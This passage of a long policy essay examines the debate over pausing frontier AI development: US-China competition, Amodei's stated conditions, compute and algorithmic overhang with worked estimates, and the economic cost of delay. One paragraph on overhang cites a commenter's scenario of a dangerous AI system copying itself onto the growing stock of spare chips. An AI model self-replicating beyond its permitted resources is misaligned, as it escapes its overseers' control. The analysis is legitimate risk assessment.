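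The suspicion has some basis. Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, wants everyone to stop together, but she has said that she thinks even a unilateral pause would make the world safer, because it would slow development everywhere. A small change to the second table makes this position consistent. Suppose that each side loses 3 points if one country races, as before, but 5 if both do, because greater haste increases the danger. If China races, America now gets −3 by pausing and −4 by racing. It should pause whatever China does. Few people hold this view, and most politicians would find it unacceptable, but Alexander was right to include the word "almost".

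### Amodei's dilemma

Amodei has called China his toughest dilemma. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Americans with models close to their own, he told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, that if America was two years ahead, it could use six months of the lead to work on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, there were no good options. Alexander had called using up a lead in this way burning time. The need for a lead explains why someone so worried about AI also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. At Davos, Amodei compared selling them there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

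In January 2026, Amodei agreed with Cowen about negotiation. He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's review, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, asked what evidence of danger could ever make China stop, and how Amodei was supposed to find it. The question concerns the size of d in Beijing, and nobody in the dispute has a good answer. Accidents such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face are the most likely source of an answer.

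Anthropic followed in May with a paper that described two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead in AI. In the other, China is neck and neck with it, an outcome the paper equated with authoritarian leadership in AI. The paper recommended doing more to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of holding these beliefs like a religion and ignoring evidence against them.

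Three weeks after that paper, Anthropic set out what a workable pause would need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic pointed out that the world had built verification regimes for other complex technologies. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai highlighted its reason for not acting alone, that a laboratory that stopped while its competitors advanced would fall behind without making AI safer. They understood the proposal to require the participation of both America and China.

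Amodei's September essay made the tension worse. In it, he accepted that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". The ministry was treating one executive's essay as American policy. But Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made a fair complaint to the Global Times, a state newspaper, that Amodei wanted cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

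In the tables, chip controls could make China more or less likely to accept a deal. They make racing less rewarding for China, but they also make it harder for China to believe that America would keep the deal. Beijing's statements so far are evidence only for the second effect, though governments often denounce a proposal before bargaining over it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues. He asked what it means to lead, on which capabilities and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. Amodei would have to answer that the lead gives time for safety work. That answer is coherent only if the leader uses that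 time for safety, and by Raschka's figure there isn't much of it left.

On 7 December 2026, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei supports a pause on frontier development only if it is global, verifiable and includes China, and that he warned against America delaying alone. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He can think a pause is infeasible and still say on what terms he would accept one, but it is harder to see why he would accept one he considers undesirable, unless he meant only a unilateral pause.

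His condition may be easier to meet than sceptics think. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues against waiting for a futuristic device that makes cheating impossible, and proposes that America and China give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised similar access to evaluators at home. Letting in auditors who answer partly to a rival government is a much bigger step, and their audits would not cover a secret military programme.

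Someone would also have to propose a deal. Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy defence secretary under President Biden, has said it is "absolutely possible" for the two countries to agree on rules for AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, responding to a later plan for such a deal, was less hopeful. He wrote that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and that this deal too would need a right-wing president, within three or four years, with firm support from his own side and at least a little trust from the other. Trump has firm support from his own side, but he rejected the September call for a slowdown.

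## Would progress have jumped once the pause ended?

Some critics thought the dangerous part of a pause would be its end, even if China and everyone else kept to it. They worried about overhang, the unused capacity that would build up while training large models was barred and that companies could then use all at once. Most of these critics took AI risk seriously and feared that a pause would increase it.

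### How capacity builds up

A limit on large training runs still allows two kinds of progress. Chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, which creates a compute overhang. Researchers find ways to get the same performance with less computation, which creates an algorithmic overhang. When the limit ends, a company can combine the new chips and methods to train a model well beyond the last one it was allowed to build. The models in between are never built, so safety researchers can't study them and engineers can't find their faults while the systems are still fairly weak.

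In Astral Codex Ten's account of the September 2023 debate, Alexander argued that progress would jump after a simple six-month pause. He thought the pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly and would not slow hardware at all, so companies would then rush to use six months of improvements at once. He concluded that such a pause would be counterproductive, because gradual progress seemed safer to him than sudden progress.

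Companies would use some of the algorithmic overhang before the pause ended, because they could apply better methods at once to models just under the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After six months at those rates, a company under a GPT-4-sized limit could match a model that had previously needed 1.7 to 7.7 times as much compute. Companies could not use the compute overhang this way, because they could not pool the extra chips in one large run, though they could still use them to serve customers.

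### A worked example

Effective compute is the compute that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Let s be the share of normal progress that continues during a six-month pause. At s = 1, chips and methods pile up as if nothing had happened, and at s = 0 they stand still. The pause then stores up s × 6 months of progress, which gives

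- a jump at the end of 12^(s/2), and
- a net delay of (1 − s) × 6 months.

If s is 1, the first model after the pause uses about 3.5 times the effective compute of the last one before it, and the pause delays nothing. If s is 0.5, that model uses about 1.9 times as much, and the pause delays progress by three months.

The larger the jump after the six-month pause, the smaller the delay, so a critic can't complain of both at full strength. A critic who calls the pause useless because all other work would carry on assumes s is near 1 and should expect the largest jump, while one who calls it a disaster for progress assumes s is near 0 and should expect almost no jump.

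The growth rates in the example are a little out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, which is narrow for this subject.

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a 3-fold gain a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raised the best guess to about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and warned that the guess might change from day to day. The 60-fold estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how fast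 the compute needed to reach a level of performance falls once some model has reached it. Followers can train on a leader's output, which makes catching up easier without helping anyone go further, so the lower figures are a better guide to progress at the frontier.

With training compute growing 5-fold a year, the results are as follows.

| Growth in efficiency a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Jump if all progress continues (no delay) | Jump if half continues (three months' delay) |
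|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Epoch AI's interval) | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's earlier estimate) | 15-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 50-fold | 7.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 50-fold (top of the interval) | 250-fold | 15.8-fold | 4.0-fold |

GPT-4 took about seventy times as much compute to train as GPT-3 and came out almost three years later. If methods improved 3-fold a year in between, the gap in effective compute was roughly 1,400-fold. Closing that gap would take more than five successive 3.9-fold jumps. If methods improved 10-fold a year, the gap and the jump would both be larger, and it would still take more than five jumps. So the largest plausible jump after a six-month pause was somewhat under a fifth of the step OpenAI took from GPT-3 to GPT-4 without any pause.

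### How much would have carried on?

The example depends heavily on s. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the two extremes. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that pauses rejoins the curve where it would have been without the pause. In the other, the company resumes where it left off, at its old speed. The post places the truth somewhere in between but leaves open where.

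There are good reasons to think s is below 1. A company learns from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations will go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, recruits and data about how people use them. A pause of a few years would have weakened all of these. Six months would have weakened them much less, because the companies could have kept selling their existing models.

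Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If chips had kept improving during a six-month pause, and methods had kept improving 3-fold a year, but companies had stopped raising their training budgets, effective compute would have grown about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. That makes s about 0.55, the jump 2.1-fold and the delay a little under three months. If budgets had kept rising too, the jump would have been 3.9-fold with no delay. The actual result would probably have fallen between these two cases.

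Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, so Alexander's picture of Moore's law continuing through a pause fits 2023 rather badly. The number of chips did grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was rising roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 arrived. A company that had ordered H100s before the pause would have received them during it, and those deliveries would have been the main source of a compute overhang.

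Some of the growth in training compute can't accumulate during a pause. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs. A company can train for longer whenever it is willing to wait, and a pause doesn't shorten that wait.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023, goes further. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives AI forward, including chips, chip factories, research and people entering the field, and that many of the steps involved have to happen in order. Chips were scarce at the time, which the post takes as evidence that no sudden jump would follow a pause, because the other bottlenecks would remain. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, asking whether a pause wouldn't give companies time to stockpile chips if those were the bottleneck. Others added that Nvidia also sells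 to gamers and to companies running existing models, and that a fall in investment would take years to affect what the factories produced. The commenters have the better argument about a six-month pause, but the post's argument becomes stronger if the pause is long enough for chipmakers to change their plans.

Lifland's estimate of Anthropic's recent delay supports the commenters' view. If postponing one training run for six weeks gains two or three days, then s is about 0.94. At Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency, the postponed run would use about one and a half times as much effective compute as it otherwise would have, which is a drawback but hardly a leap. The estimate concerns one company in 2026, when laboratories have many more ways to use their chips than they had in 2023, so s would probably have been lower for a general pause in 2023.

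Past technologies offer little evidence on this question. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for examples in other fields and found none. That is weaker evidence against a jump than it sounds, because few technologies have ever stopped for years while the things they depend on kept improving. AI Impacts doubted that a good parallel exists.

### How long a pause has to be before the jump matters

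Barnett, the Epoch AI researcher who thought the letter might do net harm, considered the overhang a serious cost of any such ban. In a series of tweets in 2023, he argued that the best hope for AI was gradual progress, with people testing safety ideas on slightly stronger models each time. Companies currently can't make their training runs a million times larger quickly, and he feared that a long ban would remove this limit. Governments might also lift the ban in a hurry, for instance if a war broke out and America wanted powerful AI to win it. He expected supporters who saw the jump coming to extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger.

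Mowshowitz agreed about long pauses. In his post on the letter, he called the concern real "if you pause for a lot longer and then someone resumes", and admitted that there were no easy answers, though he pointed out that the alternative was a race at full speed. He also thought safety tests would work least well for large jumps in capability. But he didn't think six months was long enough to worry about, and the figures support that view. His own guess, that OpenAI would have trained something like a "GPT-5.2" six months late, amounts to an s of nearly 1, and even then the jump is small compared with the usual gap between model generations.

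Alexander was right that a simple pause replaces gradual progress with sudden progress, at least when s is high. How much this matters depends on what people would have learned from the models that the pause prevented. In 2023 they would have lost very little, since nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 until March 2024. Alexander reported that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. He said a lot depended on this question and wanted broader surveys.

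An overhang makes a pause worse than no pause only if the jump afterward is very fast. According to the LessWrong post, if the last stretch before superhuman AI would normally take a couple of years, the overhang does harm only if companies use it up in much less time, perhaps a few months. Otherwise researchers get about as much time with the strongest models as they would have had anyway, plus the pause. A large training run alone takes months, and a company trying to build a model many times bigger than its last may well prefer to build a smaller version first.

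A longer pause could have led to a much larger jump. One commenter on the post estimated a factor of about 32,000 after three years. He assumed that chips would improve 4-fold in each of three generations, or 64-fold in total, that methods would improve by at least as much, and that companies would be willing to spend eight times more on a single run. His figure for chips was much too high. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the chips that a dollar buys get only about 3.3 times better in three years. With that figure, his estimate falls to about 1,700, which is still more than the entire increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in one step.

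Whether progress jumps also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts notes that an overhang does no harm while the rule holds and nobody evades it. But the rule might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a shock from abroad. Stein-Perlman told Alexander that he especially feared this last possibility, because he hoped a pause would last until artificial general intelligence arrived, so that nobody would ever use the stored-up capacity. A fixed-length pause, like the one the letter mainly requested, is the most likely to end all at once.

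The obvious remedy is to raise the ceiling gradually. Barnett replied that progress would still be less gradual later than if nobody had paused, though he thought a mathematical model would be needed to show it. The simple model above shows part of this. If s is 1 and a regulator lets companies return to the old path over the six months after the pause, effective compute has to grow 15-fold in those six months instead of 3.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress is then twice as fast as normal until companies catch up. A regulator could avoid this by never letting them catch up, but the pause would then become a lasting delay.

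A commenter on AI Impacts' post described a different kind of overhang. GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train, but about eight can run it, so the machines that train such a model could run more than a thousand copies as soon as it was finished. If a dangerous system could copy itself to other computers, a limit on training that let the world's stock of chips keep growing would give it more places to go. This problem exists without a pause, but a long pause would make it worse.

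### Would researchers have turned to better methods?

So far s has been a single number, but a pause might affect methods differently from chips, and methods might even improve faster. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed considerations on both sides in an online discussion of the pause.

A pause could slow algorithmic progress in three ways. Coding and research assistants built on language models would be worse than without a pause. Some improvements may be discovered only by doing many GPT-4-sized runs. And companies might have less profit to put back into research. On the other hand, giant training runs may distract researchers from looking for better ideas. If the frontier stood still, it would also become cheaper to reach, so more companies and a wider range of researchers could compete on method alone. Byrnes thought that a pause would probably produce more algorithmic progress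 on balance, but he wasn't very confident.

He was also more worried by the prospect than most people. He suspected that language models would level off and that the real danger was a kind of AI not yet invented. If so, a pause that pushed researchers away from scaling and towards new ideas might bring the danger closer. He gave little weight to AI research assistants, which he compared to the software libraries and question-and-answer websites that programmers already used. That was reasonable in 2023, but by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development, so a pause today would deprive researchers of more help.

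AI Impacts doubted that companies could make much more algorithmic progress simply by shifting staff effort to it, reasoning that if they could, they would probably be doing so already. Barnett thought work on methods would carry on much as before, because large experiments didn't seem vastly more informative than medium-sized ones.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since tested this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each one. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips at once. About half would have been possible even if research had been capped at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or at eight H100 chips.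 He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A limit at GPT-4's level would have been far looser than either of those. The compute used to develop the improvements in his list grew about 2.5-fold a year. He projected that by 2028 a typical improvement, leaving aside those that need almost no compute, would take about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. If the trend held, the typical improvement would not need as much compute as GPT-4 until about 2031. He counted only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests at full scale, so the researchers used more compute than his figures show. But he thinks they could probably have managed with less if compute had been scarce, so his figures are not a minimum for what the improvements required. His list also omits improvements that closed laboratories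 keep secret, which may have taken different amounts of compute.

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of what engineers can do when chips are scarce. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare it with Llama 3.1, a model of similar or slightly lower quality. DeepSeek used 2.8 million hours of chip time and Meta used 30.8 million, eleven times as much, on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The comparison only partly supports Byrnes's guess that a shortage of compute makes researchers focus on better methods, because DeepSeek matched an existing level of performance without going far beyond it. DeepSeek's head said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

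The same researchers divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those whose benefits appear mainly in large models. In small experiments, the first group made training up to 3.5 times more efficient, while the second made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson concludes from his team's work that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The team's paper is more cautious, stating that researchers often discover such improvements in small experiments and only see their full value later.

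*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that progress in methods depends on scale. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of small models at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency less than 10-fold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came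 from two changes, the Transformer itself and a correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was the growing benefit of two old ones as companies spent more on compute. A pause in scaling would have paused that growth too. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers might overlook a valuable method because it does poorly in a small test. The evidence has a large gap, however. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

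Slower improvement in methods would make the jump after a pause smaller. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes argued that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core methods had produced less than a 10-fold gain in total since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He thought Epoch AI's figure of 3-fold a year was mostly an artefact of its calculation, which counts the Transformer's growing advantage over a design nobody uses any more as progress from new methods. He also doubted Amodei's guess that methods were improving 4-fold a year, because that would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years. If methods improve 30 percent a year and training compute grows 5-fold a year, the largest jump after a six-month pause would be about 2.5-fold.

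Byrnes's figure leaves out data, which he and Epoch AI both think is important. Companies now pay experts to write training material, filter out the worst of what they collect and train small models on the output of large ones. None of this needs a run above GPT-4's size, so it would have continued throughout a pause. As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He guessed that cheaper hardware explained a factor of 6, better core methods 5, better engineering 2.5 and better data 8. Without the hardware gains, the fall is 100-fold, or a little under 2-fold a year, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The check covers only one small model and his split is a guess, but the total fall in cost was measured.

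During the six-month pause the letter proposed, methods would have improved at close to their normal speed, because nearly everything researchers needed fell below the limit. Over several years, s would probably fall. Experiments would outgrow the limit, improvements that pay off only at larger scale would go unused or undiscovered, and investment in chips might drop. The usual calculation for long pauses holds s at 1, so it overstates the jump. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a three-year pause at s = 1 would end in a jump of about 3,400-fold and delay nothing. At s = 0.5, the jump would be 58-fold and the pause would delay progress by eighteen months. That jump is still more than half the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, so Barnett's objection to a long pause that ends abruptly would still apply.

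## What would the delay have cost?

Overhang mostly worried people who were afraid of AI. The economists who opposed the letter objected more simply that AI would do a great deal of good and a pause would delay it. They call such a loss an opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing one course over another. It is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have died waiting for a drug that a delayed model would have helped to find. The critics of 2023 asserted this cost more often than they measured it. It can be roughly estimated, but the estimate depends heavily on how much good one thinks the pause would have delayed.

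### Cures, productivity and jobs

Cowen expected a pause to hurt small companies, and he asked on Marginal Revolution what would happen if one of them had an AI that might help cure cancer. He saw little evidence that supporters had thought through such side effects.

Pethokoukis, the economic policy writer, argued the case at more length. Less than two days before the letter appeared, he had written that generative AI might end half a century of slow productivity growth in America. In *No to the AI Pause*, an issue of his newsletter, he asked how the pandemic would have gone if somebody had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. He also suggested that a pause in atomic weapons research in the 1930s might have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. Like Cowen, he feared that a temporary halt would become permanent and deprive humanity of a powerful tool.

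The same issue carried an interview with Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro thought slowing AI would mainly delay its use in health care, education and other fields, and that safety work could continue alongside development. He predicted that officials would keep hesitating until they feared headlines about the harm caused by delay.

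Covid vaccines are a good example of the harm a delay can do. They saved millions of lives in their first year, and a delay of a few months then would have been a disaster. The atomic bomb is an odder example, because many people would have welcomed a delay.

Ozimek objected to a pause meant to protect jobs. The letter had prompted this objection by asking whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". Economists usually count saved labour as a gain. If a machine does a job more cheaply, customers have money left for other things and the worker can produce something else, although some workers lose badly. A pause for the sake of jobs would deliberately give up this gain. It would also have protected few jobs, because companies could have kept automating work with GPT-4. Mowshowitz shared the objection but thought the pause had a different purpose.

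### What people could have gone on using

The pause would have stopped only the largest training runs, and people could have kept using existing models. Cowen's cancer start-up could have carried on, and so could most work on scientific AI. AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and won two of its makers a Nobel Prize, took a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute to train.

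Castro's interview gives another reason to doubt that the loss would have been large. He said that health care, education and transport had the most to gain from AI but might be the slowest to change because they are so heavily regulated. If hospitals and schools had barely begun to use GPT-4, they would not have lost much by waiting a little longer for its successor.

The critics have a better argument than the one about start-ups. Each generation of models builds on the last, so a pause in 2023 might have delayed everything that came after it. The world would then go some months without the best future AI, which would be able to do far more than GPT-4 could. Nobody would have been harmed if OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had arrived a few months late. But cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if a complete cure came six months late, about five million more people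 would die.

### A break-even sum

If a pause costs D lives and a catastrophe would kill all N people alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, when it cuts the probability of extinction by more than D/N. With 8 billion people alive, the thresholds are as follows.

| Lives lost through the delay | Cut in extinction risk at which the pause breaks even | As a share of a 20% risk | As a share of a 1% risk |
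|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points | 1 part in 1,600 | 1 part in 80 |
| 5 million (a complete cure for cancer) | 0.0625 points | 1 part in 320 | 1 part in 16 |
| 30 million (nearly all deaths in six months) | 0.375 points | 1 part in 53 | 3 parts in 8 |

The bottom row is close to the worst case for a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months, and the row is calculated as if advanced AI would prevent almost all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Even then, someone who puts the risk from AI at 20 percent should accept the pause if it removes a fiftieth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1 percent should accept the pause only if it removes more than a third. Hardly anyone expected a six-month pause to reduce the risk by that much.

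Counting lives rather than years of life overstates the harm of delaying ordinary medical progress, perhaps several times over, because most people who die in any half-year are old. If a cure gave them ten more years on average, while extinction took forty years from everybody, the bottom figure would fall to about 0.09 points. If AI ended ageing, people who died during the delay would lose about as many years as people killed by extinction, and the original figure would be roughly right.

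### What the sum leaves out

A pause could also delay gains in income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, six times what the average American consumes in a year. Suppose that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and that a pause delays the change by six months. Incomes are then about 4 percent lower in every later year. Dividing by six gives the cut in extinction risk needed to offset the lost income, roughly 0.67 percentage points. This is more than the cut needed to offset all the deaths in six months. If AI adds only one point a year to growth, the figure is about 0.08. Both figures are upper limits, because people value their lives more highly relative to income as they get richer.

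If 100 billion people who might live later count as much as those alive today, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay falls from 0.375 to 0.028 percentage points. Future people would also lose something from a delay, but they would lose far more by never existing.

If developers caught up after a pause, AI would arrive less than six months late. That would reduce the loss from the delay, but it would also give researchers less extra time to work on safety before dangerous systems arrived. The required reduction in risk is therefore best measured per month of net delay. In the bottom row of the table, each month has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to justify the delay.

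The calculation is least helpful on whether a pause would lower the risk at all. If six months of safety work had only a one-in-ten chance of helping, it had to cut the risk by 3.75 points when it did help for the pause to be worthwhile. Alexander and Belrose thought that a simple pause could make matters worse, through overhang or by helping less careful competitors. If they were right, the pause was a bad idea even if the delay itself did no harm. Cowen's point about lost cures affects the decision only for people who think the pause would have made AI somewhat safer, and it matters most for those who also think the risk was small.

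### Growth against survival

In his paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. At 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, however high income rises.

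In his simpler model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes, and each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, which here is 10. That value starts at 6. With a risk aversion of 1, it reaches 10 after forty years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never run the AI.

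Jones admitted that he had made up the risk figures. His model can settle little, because a risk of 1 percent a year gives forty years of growth and 2 percent gives none, and nobody can choose between those figures with any confidence.

In his second model, society takes a one-off risk when it adopts AI. He calculated the highest risk worth accepting if AI brings 10 percent growth or, in an extreme case, immediate infinite consumption. He then repeated the calculation assuming that AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

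| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most economists use values above 1, and at those values even infinite wealth adds little. Longer lives add a great deal, because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. So the gains in cancer treatment and health care that Cowen and Castro mentioned justify much more risk than the productivity gains Pethokoukis emphasised.

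These percentages compare adopting AI now with never having it. Each is an estimate of B/(B + L), the threshold from the dispute over the burden of proof. A threshold of 4.9 percent implies that catastrophe is about nineteen times as bad as success is good, and 29 percent implies about two and a half times. But the letter asked for a six-month pause. Someone could accept a 29 percent risk rather than live without AI forever and still think it worth waiting half a year to lower the risk to 28 percent, a trade the break-even calculation would strongly favor.

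The difference between pausing AI and refusing it matters most for future people. Jones found that giving them more weight makes society accept less risk if AI only raises incomes, but far more if it lengthens lives. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because refusing AI would deny longer lives to every later generation. A pause would deny longer lives to almost no one in those generations.

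Jones recognised that his model left out the option of waiting until safety work had lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in a post on *The AI Dilemma* for effective altruists, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones observed that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of a year's output, through lost economic activity, to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That risk is close to the highest break-even figure for lives lost. By that standard, a delay of a few months would hardly be extravagant, provided it worked.

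Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They imagined a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and an economy run by AI, where growth might approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. The AI economy can go wrong in several ways. In one, the AI maximises a measure of consumption that omits something people need to stay alive, such as fresh water.

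With a risk aversion above 1, their planner would sacrifice a lot to reduce the danger, and might give up on advanced AI entirely if the danger could not fall to zero. With a risk aversion of 1 or less, where wellbeing has no ceiling, the planner would not give up on AI entirely but would still sacrifice a lot for safety. In their main set-up the reward for taking the risk is higher consumption, so the result doesn't address Jones's point about longer lives. They also question who decides, since a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and these people seem unusually willing to take risks on everyone's behalf.

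### How fast the benefits arrive

Jones has since argued that the economic gains will come slowly. *AI and Our Economic Future*, his article in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A modern desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

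In a simple version of Jones's model, some tasks are easy to automate and others are hard, and the economy needs both. If the easy tasks account for a share s of output and machines become infinitely good at them, output rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Perfect automation of a third of the economy would therefore produce a one-time 50 percent rise in output. American income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones thinks growth could pass 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly everything, but he expects that to take decades. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from his work. Jones finished his article before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has worked for the company since 30 June.

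Even if AI's benefits arrive slowly, a pause that pushes the whole path back by six months still loses the world six months of whatever AI eventually provides. But if hospitals, factories and regulators set the pace, a better model that comes a few months late will hardly slow them, because they are still learning to use the previous one. The risks may come sooner than the benefits. Jones points out that an attacker has to break only one link, so someone could do great harm with an AI that excels at hacking long before AI transforms the economy. If he is right, a delay sacrifices less than Pethokoukis feared and may prevent more harm.

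Pethokoukis himself described a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026). About 80 percent of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the general public expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. They answered in the spring, before the summer when, by Amodei's account, AI began to speed up its own development.

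One cost of a pause has grown since 2023, because a pause now would come in the middle of an investment boom. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column from a centre that polls leading economists, mentions the fear of extinction but soon turns to the danger that the boom poses to the economy. It quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will reach 1.8 percent of American output this year. Much of that money buys chips for running models rather than training them, so a halt to training would not stop all of the investment. But it might scare investors, which was a much smaller worry when the letter came out.

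### Bostrom's operation

In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the letter had cited, made the strongest case for hurrying in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient will die fairly soon without the operation, so the question is how long to wait for a better surgeon. The blog Marginal Revolution shared the paper's abstract.

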